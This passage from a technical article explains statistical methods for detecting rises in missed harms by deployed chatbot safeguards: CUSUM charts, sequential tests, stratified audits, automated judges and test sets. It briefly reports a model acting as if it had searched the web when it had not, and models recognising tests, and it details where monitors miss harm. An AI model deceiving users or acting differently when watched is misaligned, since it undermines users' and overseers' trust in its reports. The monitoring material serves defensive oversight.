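| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | +1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | −0.23 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | +2.55 | 3.48 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | +1.85 | 5.33 |

The alarm goes off in week 7, the fourth week at the higher rate. No single week has reached 9 misses, so the rule with that limit would not have raised an alarm yet.

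Without the floor at zero, the score after 50 ordinary weeks would be about −46, and a doubling of the rate would then need about 43 weeks to raise it to 4. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, criticise a popular hospital chart for this reason. It plots expected minus observed deaths since monitoring began, and they say it can "build up credit" during good periods. In one of their simulations, six patients in a row died just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was above its limit in every run, and the other chart was above its limit in 32% of runs.

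Ward and colleagues show that S is also the largest total of the steps from any starting week to the present, or zero if every total is negative. S therefore measures the strongest evidence for a rise that began in an unknown week and has continued until now, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether to compare the last two weeks or the last ten. Ward and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed window, some CUSUM would detect everything the window would detect.

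The analyst has to choose R. If the true rate is r times the old one, the average step is m(r ln R − R + 1), which is positive only when r exceeds (R − 1)/ln R. For R = 2 this threshold is 1.44, so after a rise of 40% the score still tends to fall back to zero, and only a chance cluster of events sets off the alarm. A smaller R makes smaller rises easier to detect, though they remain hard to find. In another of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after the first hundred patients. After another hundred patients, a chart designed for a doubling of the odds was above its limit in 12% of runs. They report that a chart designed for the actual rise would have signalled in 15%.

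Some later methods avoid fixing R. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a chart that estimates the size of the rise from the data, although it can be unstable early on and unreliable where there are few cases. Ward and colleagues developed an algorithm that in effect runs the CUSUM for every value of R at once. They designed it for small satellites that detect gamma-ray bursts with limited computing power, and report that it needs half as much computation as the existing search over a set of windows.

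### Setting the threshold

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm, and its threshold controls how often this happens. The analyst simulates many series of weekly counts at the old rate, runs the chart on each, and records how long it takes to reach the threshold. The mean of these times is the average run length. If this mean is too short, the analyst raises the threshold and repeats the simulation. Running the chart on counts simulated at the higher rate gives the average delay in detecting the rise.

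In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) replace the simulation with a calculation that treats the possible values of S as the states of a Markov chain. That calculation gives the CUSUM figures below for the invented operator.

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more in one week | 30 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
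| 9 or more in one week | 263 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 93 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 320 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 810 weeks | 5.1 weeks |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 4 has fewer false alarms than the rule with a limit of 9, and it detects a doubling two weeks sooner. It still has about a 15% chance of a false alarm in any one year. Each extra point on the threshold makes false alarms roughly three times rarer and adds only about a week to the delay, at least for a rise as large as a doubling.

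The delay of 4.3 weeks is shorter than the six or seven weeks of data per period needed to compare two periods, partly because the CUSUM treats the old rate as known. If the true old rate were 4 a week but the operator had set it at 3, the average step would be −0.23 instead of −0.92, and false alarms would be much more frequent. A long, stable baseline is therefore worth having.

Clustered harms also make false alarms more frequent. Suppose the 3 misses a week come from an average of one person a week, and each such person obtains three harmful replies. Four such people in one week would add 12 events and lift S from zero past 4 at once. This happens by chance in about 1.9% of weeks, so the operator would get a false alarm more than once a year instead of once in six years. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a CUSUM that estimates overdispersion from the baseline data and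 takes m from a regression, which can include an offset for exposure.

No threshold protects against a change in reporting. The "report" button in the earlier example, which raised reporting from 40% to 70%, would raise the operator's count from 3 events a week to 5.25. S would then rise by 0.64 a week on average and reach the threshold within a couple of months. Staff at the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through health records, had a similar problem when they tested their method on older vaccines. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had a strong trend over time, probably because data collection had improved, and a vaccine known to carry more risk appeared safer than its replacement.

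### Risk adjustment

The expected count m can also allow for a mix shift. In the earlier example of short and long conversations, the new mix alone raised the expected harms from 195 to 290, which would soon trigger an alarm on a chart with m fixed at 195.

Steiner and colleagues solved this problem for heart surgery, where some patients are far more likely to die than others. Their method gives each case its own prior risk p, estimated from past data. The score for a case is

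ln R − ln(1 + (R − 1)p) if harm occurs

−ln(1 + (R − 1)p) if it doesn't

where R is now the ratio of the odds of harm, which is almost the same as the rate ratio when harm is rare. For small p, the second logarithm is close to (R − 1)p. Adding up a week's cases then gives x ln R − (R − 1) × (sum of p), which is the Poisson step with m replaced by the sum of the individual risks.

An unexpected harm adds more to the score than an expected one. For R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67, and survival subtracts only 0.024. For a much sicker patient, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. Steiner and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 4.5 would give an average of 9,600 patients between false alarms, or about nine years at the hospital they studied. The chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A chart that added up observed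 minus expected deaths, set to the same false-alarm rate, took 485.

Risk adjustment has two weaknesses for a chatbot operator. Like standardisation, it can hide the harm that a new model causes by making conversations longer. It can also miss small, gradual changes if the operator keeps re-estimating the risks from recent data. Steiner and colleagues point out that this happens because each slightly worse month becomes part of the baseline. An operator could therefore fail to notice the decay of a detector like the one that Piet and colleagues studied, which took place over nine months.

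### The sequential test used for vaccines

Vaccine monitoring uses a related method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, define it for a running total of c adverse events where μ were expected. The statistic is (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ) when c exceeds μ, and zero otherwise. This is the log-likelihood ratio with R set to its best estimate, c/μ, so R doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The alarm sounds when the statistic reaches a critical value, usually between 3 and 4 for a 5% chance of any false alarm before a planned end. If a vaccine doubles the risk from the start and monitoring ends at 50 expected events, the alarm comes on average after about 9 expected events, or three weeks at 3 a week. The test suits a new product, whose excess risk is present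 from the first dose, but it is slower for a service that deteriorates later. After 50 normal weeks at 3 events a week, a doubling would take about 14 weeks to reach 4.11, the critical value Kulldorff and Silva give for a limit of 250 expected events. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* adds that most such tests assume that counts already tested won't change, an assumption that late reports can violate.

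### Confidence sequences

Some operators may want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, especially if an alarm means withdrawing a product. They can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence bounds, one for each time an analyst might look at the data. The chance that any of these bounds is ever wrong is at most δ, for example 5%. With ordinary 95% intervals, each look has a 5% chance of error, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of looks.

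A bet at fair odds shows how such a guarantee can hold for ever. A gambler starts with £1, can never go into debt, and neither gains nor loses on average. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty, because otherwise the average would exceed £1. The likelihood ratio behind the CUSUM behaves like the gambler's money, because it is a product of weekly factors R^x e^(−m(R − 1)), each of which averages exactly 1 while the rate is unchanged. Without a floor, the sum of the CUSUM's steps therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching ln 20, or 3.0. The floor in effect tops the money back up to £1 whenever it falls below that, so the CUSUM eventually crosses any threshold even if the rate never changes.

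An analyst can turn bets into a lower bound on a miss rate by imagining one gambler for each possible rate. Each gambler bets that the true rate is higher than their assigned rate, at odds that would be fair if the two were equal. When a gambler reaches £20, the analyst rules out that gambler's rate. The lower bound is the smallest rate that remains. It is too high only if the gambler assigned to the true rate reaches £20, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

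In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) compared a betting bound with an ordinary one on simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose true average was 0.6. Both bounds were allowed an error rate of 10%. When the researchers computed the bounds once, at a sample size fixed in advance, both stayed within that limit. When they checked after every new observation, the ordinary bound's error rate quickly passed 10%, while the betting bound's did not.

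### Monitoring the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to monitor deployed machine-learning models. They argue that an alarm should respond to the model's errors rather than to every change in the data, because many changes in a model's inputs do no harm. The user chooses a loss for each case, within fixed limits, and the risk is the average expected loss. If the data are a random sample of hazardous requests, and the loss is 1 for a missed request and 0 for a blocked one, the risk is the safeguard's miss rate.

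The method has two stages. Before deployment, the analyst labels a sample and calculates an upper bound U on the original risk. After deployment, the analyst adds newly labelled cases and keeps updating a lower bound L(t) on the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

L(t) > U + ε

where ε is the tolerance, the amount of worsening that the user is willing to ignore. If U has an error probability of at most δ₁ and the whole sequence L(t) has one of at most δ₂, then the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. Here a false alarm means an alarm when the running risk has never exceeded the original risk by more than ε. With a suitable choice of bound, the guarantee holds even if the risk keeps drifting, provided that the cases are independent.

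Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits. They then gave it batches of 50 images, either clean or with one kind of corruption, and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10%. They repeated each setting 50 times. The method found no deterioration on clean images, and only shifted images were consistently harmful enough to trigger an alarm. Shifting was arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye, so someone judging by how much the images had changed could easily have worried about the wrong corruptions.

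A rare harm requires a larger initial sample. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 hazardous requests before launch and finds a miss rate of 2%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how much the losses vary, adds 4.3 percentage points at an error probability of 2.5%. The upper bound U is then 6.3%, so a doubling of the miss rate to 4% can never trigger the alarm. The operator would need about 74,000 labels to reduce the margin to half a percentage point. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance, which are much tighter when most losses are zero. The method also needs correct labels for the cases it uses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends it to services with few correct labels.

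### The delay caused by a running average

A more serious weakness for long-running services is the running risk itself. Suppose the miss rate has been 2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 4%. After w more weeks, the average since launch is

2% + 2% × w / (50 + w)

With a tolerance of half a point, the average has to pass 2.5%, which takes 17 weeks. This assumes the miss rate is known exactly each week, so uncertainty in the bounds can only lengthen the wait. The invented operator, whose misses rose from 300 to 600 a week, would have 5,100 additional misses over that time.

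If the service has run for n weeks and the risk then jumps by d, the average since launch takes nε / (d − ε) weeks to pass the tolerance ε. In the example this is n/3, so the same jump after two years would take 35 weeks to pass the tolerance. The average also lags when the risk rises gradually. If the miss rate rises in a straight line from launch, the average shows only half of the current increase.

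The digit experiment could not reveal this delay because each run used one kind of image throughout. Zhang and colleagues still define harmful degradation by the average since launch. That average is suitable for judging whether a service has been worse overall than its developer promised, but not for an operator who wants to know whether the safeguard is failing now.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The test that begins in the week of the jump uses no earlier data, so the long good record no longer dilutes the evidence. However, this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Because new tests keep starting, a false alarm will eventually occur, and the method guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With one new test a week and δ = 5%, that minimum is only 20 weeks,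 so an operator who wanted 320 weeks would set δ at about 0.3%.

The real interval between false alarms can be much longer than the guaranteed one. The CUSUM is a set of tests, one starting at every time step, each with δ = e^(−threshold). For a threshold of 4, the guaranteed interval is 55 weeks, while the calculated average was 320. Running this many tests is practical for weekly data, since ten years would require only about 520. Ward and colleagues' algorithm searches all start times with little computation, even for streams that arrive much faster. It assumes Poisson counts and a good estimate of the background rate, whereas the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas allows for error in the original estimate.

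An operator could also restart a single test every quarter. With perfect data and the same tolerance, the delay in the example would be at most about four weeks. But four tests a year at 5% each carry up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and a restart just after a small deterioration discards the evidence building up. Overlapping tests avoid that loss. For a count of rare harms at a known old rate, the CUSUM is the simplest choice. Where the data are labelled samples and the original risk is uncertain, restarted versions of the Podkopaev and Ramdas test are more suitable.

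### Many monitors at once

An operator will usually want to watch more than one number. A doubling of self-harm cases can go unnoticed in a total that is mostly fraud, and a safeguard may fail in one language while it works in the others. Suppose a large service runs 50 CUSUM charts, one for each combination of ten harm types and five user groups. Each chart has 3 expected events a week and a threshold of 4. One chart gives a false alarm about every 320 weeks, so all 50 give about eight a year. If real deteriorations occur twice a year, four out of five alarms will be false, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

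To bring the whole set of 50 charts back to one false alarm in 320 weeks, each chart must average 16,000 weeks between false alarms. The time to a false alarm grows roughly as e^(threshold), so the threshold has to rise by ln 50, or 3.9, to about 8. After the rate doubles, a chart climbs by 1.16 a week, so the higher threshold delays detection by another three to four weeks. The increase in the threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of charts, so going from 50 to 100 adds only another 0.7.

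With confidence sequences, the operator can divide δ among the monitors. If 50 monitors each have a 0.1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%, whether or not they share data. This is the Bonferroni correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss it for repeated looks at a single monitor, where it wastes power because successive looks overlap heavily. Monitors of different harms overlap less, so less power is lost. The operator could also divide δ unequally, giving half of the 5% to the two or three most serious harms so that their alarms come sooner, and splitting the rest among the others.

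Having too few events is often a greater problem than false alarms. If the invented operator splits its 3 discovered misses a week evenly among ten harm types, each chart has an expected count of 0.3 a week. A doubling in one type then raises that chart by only 0.12 a week, so it takes more than half a year to reach a threshold of 4. The chart of the total doesn't help, because the overall rate has risen by only 10%. If all ten types double together, the chart of the total shows the rise in about four weeks. It therefore makes sense to chart the total and add separate charts only for groups with enough events, or for harms so serious that a slow alarm is better than none.

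The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. The satellites that Ward and colleagues describe run a second, more demanding check on a possible burst and send the data to Earth only if the burst passes. An operator could likewise respond to a first alarm by having people read a few hundred recent conversations of the relevant kind. If that takes a day's work, a false alarm every six weeks is acceptable, and the thresholds can stay low.

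## Measuring harm in traffic that a safeguard let through

All the methods above start from a count of harmful outcomes. To get that count, the invented operator would have to find the misses among the 9,975,315 conversations its safeguard passes each week, all of which it logs as safe. It has so far discovered one miss in a hundred.

The simplest remedy is a random audit, in which people label a random sample of the conversations that the safeguard passed. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.3 misses on average before the miss rate doubles and 0.6 afterwards. It would contain none 74% of the time before the doubling and 55% of the time after, so finding none is weak evidence about whether the rate has doubled. Finding the 19 baseline misses needed to recognise a doubling would take about 632,000 labelled conversations. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services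 Act* sets a stricter target, an estimate within 20% of the truth with 95% probability. For misses this rare, that would take about 3.2 million labels, or a third of the week's traffic.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one harmless conversation in a thousand as harmful, the audit produces about 33 false harms for every real one. Reading every positive a second time takes little work and removes most of these errors, but careful reviewers will still disagree about some conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

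### Sampling by classifier score

A safety classifier usually gives each conversation a score and blocks those above a threshold. Many misses fall just below the threshold, so an auditor can find more of them by dividing passed traffic into strata by score and sampling the high-scoring strata more heavily. Suppose the top 1% of scores, about 100,000 conversations, holds 80% of the misses, or 240 of the 300. An auditor who reviews 10,000 of those conversations finds 24 misses before the doubling and 48 after it, if the new misses have the same spread of scores as the old ones. The one-sided p-value for that increase is about 0.003.

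If the 300 new misses come from wording that the classifier scores as harmless, the top 1% still holds 240 misses and the audit still finds 24. The table gives the expected number of misses found under three designs, each with 10,000 labels.

| Audit design | Before | After, new misses spread like the old | After, new misses all score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Top 1% of scores only | 24 | 48 | 24 |
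| 8,000 from the top 1%, 2,000 from the rest | 19.3 | 38.5 | 19.3 |

To estimate the total number of misses from a stratified audit, the analyst weights each stratum by its size:

estimated misses = sum over strata of (conversations in stratum × misses found ÷ conversations audited)

In the third design, a miss found in the top 1% counts as about 12 misses, and a miss found in the rest counts as about 4,900. Each weight is the inverse of the conversation's chance of selection, so the estimate is right on average wherever the misses lie. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* points out that this holds even when the classifier ranks conversations badly. Poor ranking only makes the estimate less precise. Weighting cannot account for conversations that had no chance of selection. An audit confined to the top 1% would still give an estimate of 240 misses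 even if there were thousands more among low-scoring conversations, so the operator has to keep sampling some of those too.

Labeling a sample of low-scoring traffic detects a rise in misses slowly. An operator who labels 2,000 low-scoring items a week finds a miss among them about once in 82 weeks before the change and once in 14 weeks after it. If one week's sample contains no misses, the 95% upper limit is still 15,000 low-scoring misses that week. A year with no finds lowers the limit to about 285 a week. Standard interval formulas omit this uncertainty because they estimate a stratum's variance from the misses found there, so the estimated variance is zero when no misses are found.

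The operator also has to choose between tracking high-scoring misses closely and estimating the total well. Under the third design, the standard error of the estimated total is about 550, no better than under a random audit, and nearly all of it comes from the low scores. Putting 83% of the labels among the low scores would minimize the standard error, but it would still be about 290, almost as large as the true total of 300. With so few labels, it makes more sense to report the two strata separately, the top 1% every week and the rest over several months.

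Stratification estimates the total better when harm is more common. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* tested it on 1.7 million news comments, using a keyword filter that caught a third of the toxic ones. Of the comments that passed, 4.1% were toxic, more than a thousand times the share of misses in the operator's passed traffic. The best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. The paper recommends dividing the comments into bins of equal size and labeling a small pilot sample from each to decide where to add more labels.

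Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version at Pinterest. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps low-scoring items in the sample. Compared with sampling by views alone, this multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 in three policy areas. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval nearly three times as wide as weighting by the score did. When they made the simulated scores less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by up to 63%. A drop in positives per thousand labels may therefore mean that the score no longer identifies the harm, even if the harm has not declined.

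An auditor can also choose conversations using a signal that is independent of the safety classifier. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to look for signs of failure in how users respond to a reply. This could reveal kinds of failure that nobody had defined in advance. It is less promising for misuse, because a user who wanted the harmful reply has no reason to object to it.

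### Errors of an automated judge

An automated judge, a model that labels traffic in place of a person, can read every passed conversation. Its errors then matter more than the size of the sample. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. In these terms, the earlier equation for the share that a classifier measures becomes

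observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999, the invented operator gets these figures.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in passed traffic | 300 | 600 |
| Misses flagged by the judge | 270 | 540 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,975 | 9,975 |
| Total flags | 10,245 | 10,515 |

The misses have doubled, but the judged rate has risen by only 2.6%. A change in the judge's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.1027% would produce the same rise.

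The standard correction mentioned earlier comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests in medicine. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction recovers the 300 misses if the error rates are exact, but in practice the operator has to estimate them from labelled conversations. If the operator tests the judge on 10,000 harmless conversations, it expects 10 false flags, with a standard deviation of about 3. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected number of misses a standard error of about 3,500. If the test produced 11 false flags instead of 10, the estimate would be minus 810 misses. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the correction turns negative whenever the observed rate is below the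 assumed false-positive rate. The operator would need about 12 million labelled harmless conversations to reduce the standard error to 100 misses.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate the calibration labels that narrows the interval. For the invented operator, nearly all the labels should go to harmless conversations, but 10,000 labels would be too few however they were allocated. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and here it is 97%.

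The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often, so its flags contain no information. Low sensitivity is a problem even without false positives. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions and found a recall (sensitivity) of about 0.2. On one set of conversations the judge reported no defects, which left nothing to correct. The paper concludes that a near-zero judged rate is uninformative about the true rate. This holds if the judge misses entire patterns of defects, because it can then report zero however common they are, and the paper did measure recall over patterns. The conclusion would be too strong for a judge that catches a random fifth of all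 defects, since zero flags in 10,000 cases would then imply at most about 15 defects.

The invented operator's judge would be much more useful with a stricter threshold or with people reading a sample of its flags. If a stricter threshold raised specificity to 0.99999 and sensitivity stayed at 0.9, total flags would rise 73% when misses doubled, from 370 to 640. But a stricter judge will usually catch fewer real misses. With the original judge, a sample of 1,000 flagged conversations would contain about 26 real misses before the doubling and 51 after it, more than an audit of 10,000 conversations in the top 1% of scores would find.

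Anthropic used this two-stage approach in a retrospective audit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later had one of its Claude models screen about 133 million exchanges from that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and most of the others from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

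The judge raised only about nine flags per million exchanges, so false positives were not the problem they are for the invented operator. How reassuring the result is depends on the judge's sensitivity. Reading flagged transcripts cannot show what the judge missed, and a random sample of unflagged ones would have to be very large to rule out a few serious cases among 133 million.

### Keeping the judge comparable over time

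For a trend, the operator needs the judge's errors to stay constant more than it needs to know them exactly. If they do, the equation for the observed rate gives

change in observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true rate

The false positives cancel, so the operator can calculate the increase in misses without a precise specificity. In the example, flags rise by 270, and dividing by 0.899 gives 300 additional misses. The operator still cannot tell whether misses went from 300 to 600 or from 3,000 to 3,300.

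To keep the judge's error rates constant, the operator has to leave its model version, instructions and threshold unchanged. An update that improved specificity from 0.999 to 0.9991 would remove about 1,000 flags a week and hide the doubling completely. When a change is unavoidable, the operator can run both versions on the same old traffic and recalculate the earlier figures. Dobi and colleagues keep model versions fixed where possible and sometimes relabel old content for this purpose. They found that recall differed by ten percentage points or more between individual models.

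A fixed judge's error rates can still drift because they depend on the text it is given. If harmless users ask more chemistry questions, specificity may fall. If the company releases a chatbot that writes in a new style, the judge may detect harmful replies less often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration across several models assumes that the judge's errors are the same for all of them. An operator can check that assumption only with new human labels. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. When measured prevalence jumps, staff also relabel the day's items and have experts check the most influential ones before they accept the rise as real. A flat series does not trigger these extra checks, so only the routine human sample can reveal that the judge has begun to miss more harm.

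OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is the most detailed published account of a developer measuring live traffic with fixed judges. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used the judges to detect up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour and reported rates per 100,000 turns. For many kinds, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions complicate the comparison. An operator who compared only one week before and one week after a release could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

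The rates in that study are the judges' outputs, not corrected estimates of true harm. They also exclude business customers, conversations with file attachments, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and temporary chats, which people with something to hide may prefer. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that small differences in method can greatly change figures for rare events, and that its later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

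Developers can measure wrongful blocks more easily than misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic. For misses, it relies on more than 1,700 hours of testers' attempts to defeat the system. Those attempts show how hard the classifiers are to defeat, but not how many misses occur in a week.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

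The Rogan–Gladen correction uses a calibration that may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues instead combine the judge's labels with a few new human labels at every step. Their estimate of the current risk is

estimated risk = η × (judged loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss on labelled cases) − η × (judged loss on labelled cases)

Each term is an average, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the judge marks 6% of a large unlabelled sample as harmful. In a separate sample labelled by people, the people mark 4% of cases as harmful and the judge marks 5%. The judge overstates harm by one percentage point there, so the estimate is 6% + 4% − 5% = 5%.

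The last two terms of the formula form the correction. If people choose the labelled cases at random from the same traffic, the judge's average differs between the two samples only by chance. The two terms with η then cancel on average, leaving only the true loss, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor or its errors change. But if staff label only the conversations that the judge has flagged, the two samples differ and the η terms no longer cancel.

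A good judge makes the estimate less variable, which allows an earlier alarm. Zhang and colleagues derive the value of η that minimises the variance:

η = covariance of true and judged loss ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of judged loss)

Here n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases at each step. If the judge's labels have no relation to the truth, η is zero and the method uses the human labels alone. The analyst may estimate η only from earlier steps, because a value fitted to the current data could introduce bias. When the method relies on the judge, the estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and this wider range loosens the confidence bounds.

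Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed the alarm rule, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its limit on the chance of any false alarm still holds. This guarantee requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but it does not cover how quickly a real worsening will be detected.

The researchers tested the method on a small language model that answered questions from five benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, they introduced harder questions, which another model had answered wrongly. The running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500. With human labels alone, the alarm came about 250 steps later, at about step 530.

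Better judges gave larger gains. With η adjusted to past data, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, much higher than many operators would accept. A stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

Wrong answers in that experiment were common, whereas only 0.003% of the invented operator's passed conversations are misses. When harm is rare, the largest share of the variance a judge can remove is roughly its sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. For the judge described above, that limit is 0.9 × 2.6%, or about 2.4%, so even judging millions of conversations would save almost no human labels. In the top 1% of scores, where misses are 80 times as common, a judge with the same error rates could remove about 62% of the variance. The judge would probably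 make more mistakes on these borderline conversations, but the method is still much more promising there than across all passed traffic.

### Fixed test requests

An operator can send its own hazardous requests instead of searching for them in traffic. Suppose it sends the same 1,000 through the live system every week. If a new threshold raises the miss rate from 2% to 4%, the number that get through rises from 20 to 40 within a week. Exposure is constant by design, and staff know that every request is hazardous. They can also grade the replies against a fixed reference to detect when a more capable model gives more damaging answers at the same miss rate.

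Test requests have to take the same path as those of ordinary users. The Next Web reports that the gap in Anthropic's screening arose because a flag meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. An operator who marked test requests as internal traffic could likewise end up testing a system that no customer uses.

A fixed test set cannot detect a change in what users send. Piet and colleagues measured a nine-month decay during which the detector never changed, so retesting it on the first month's requests at the end would have given the same result. Developers also train models on known failures, so results on a test set can keep improving after the set has stopped representing live use.

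How testers choose requests can also create an apparent improvement. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Suppose a model fails by chance on one reply in ten, and testers keep only the requests on which it failed. If they run the same model again on those requests, its failure rate will appear to fall from 100% to about 10%. Comparisons between later runs on the same set do not have this particular bias, so the operator should discard the run used for selection.

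Williams and colleagues compared a similar set of difficult prompts with a replay of recent traffic, in which a new model writes the next reply in real past conversations. In 13 cases, the live rate of some prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, no better than chance. The sample is small, and the same judges produced both the forecasts and the live rates, so any harm they consistently missed would not count as a forecasting error.

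The replay greatly underestimated how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the live rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. For all 20 kinds of misbehaviour together, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better where the rates changed substantially.

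Replay may also reduce the risk that models behave differently because they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of those from both real and replayed traffic. This shows that the model can easily distinguish traditional evaluations from real traffic when asked, but it does not prove that the model changes its behaviour during tests.

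Outside evaluators rarely have recent traffic to replay. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. In the fuller study with Williams, predictions based on conversations from 2023 and 2024 were right in 64% of comparisons about which of two later models would misbehave more often, so old requests were still somewhat useful. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private traffic.

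An operator can keep a fixed core of test requests and add a new group each month, taken from recent audits and reports. It should compare each group only with that group's earlier results. If it replaced easy requests with hard ones and reported a single miss rate, it would create a mix shift in the test.

### Reports from users and outside bodies

Reports from users, victims, doctors or the police are more direct evidence of harm than any label on a conversation. They can describe an injury or loss that happened after the chat ended, so they are one of the few sources on harm per miss. But Dobi and colleagues observe that people under-report many harms, do not report content they were looking for, and file too few reports in rare categories for reliable monitoring. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports may capture even less of the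 harm from chatbots, because the person who receives instructions for a fraud wanted them, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

People who lose access to a service have a reason to complain. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 of the bans. Appeals can reveal wrongful bans, but not harmful traffic that a safeguard missed, because nobody appeals when their traffic is let through.

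Reports also arrive late. Suppose the invented operator learns of its 3 misses a week only through reports. One fifth of the reports arrive in the week of the conversation, half within four weeks, and the rest over several months. After the miss rate doubles, the average number of reports received per week rises to only 3.6 in the first week and 4.5 in the fourth. The CUSUM designed to detect a doubling tends to rise only when this average exceeds about 4.3, which happens in about the fourth week.

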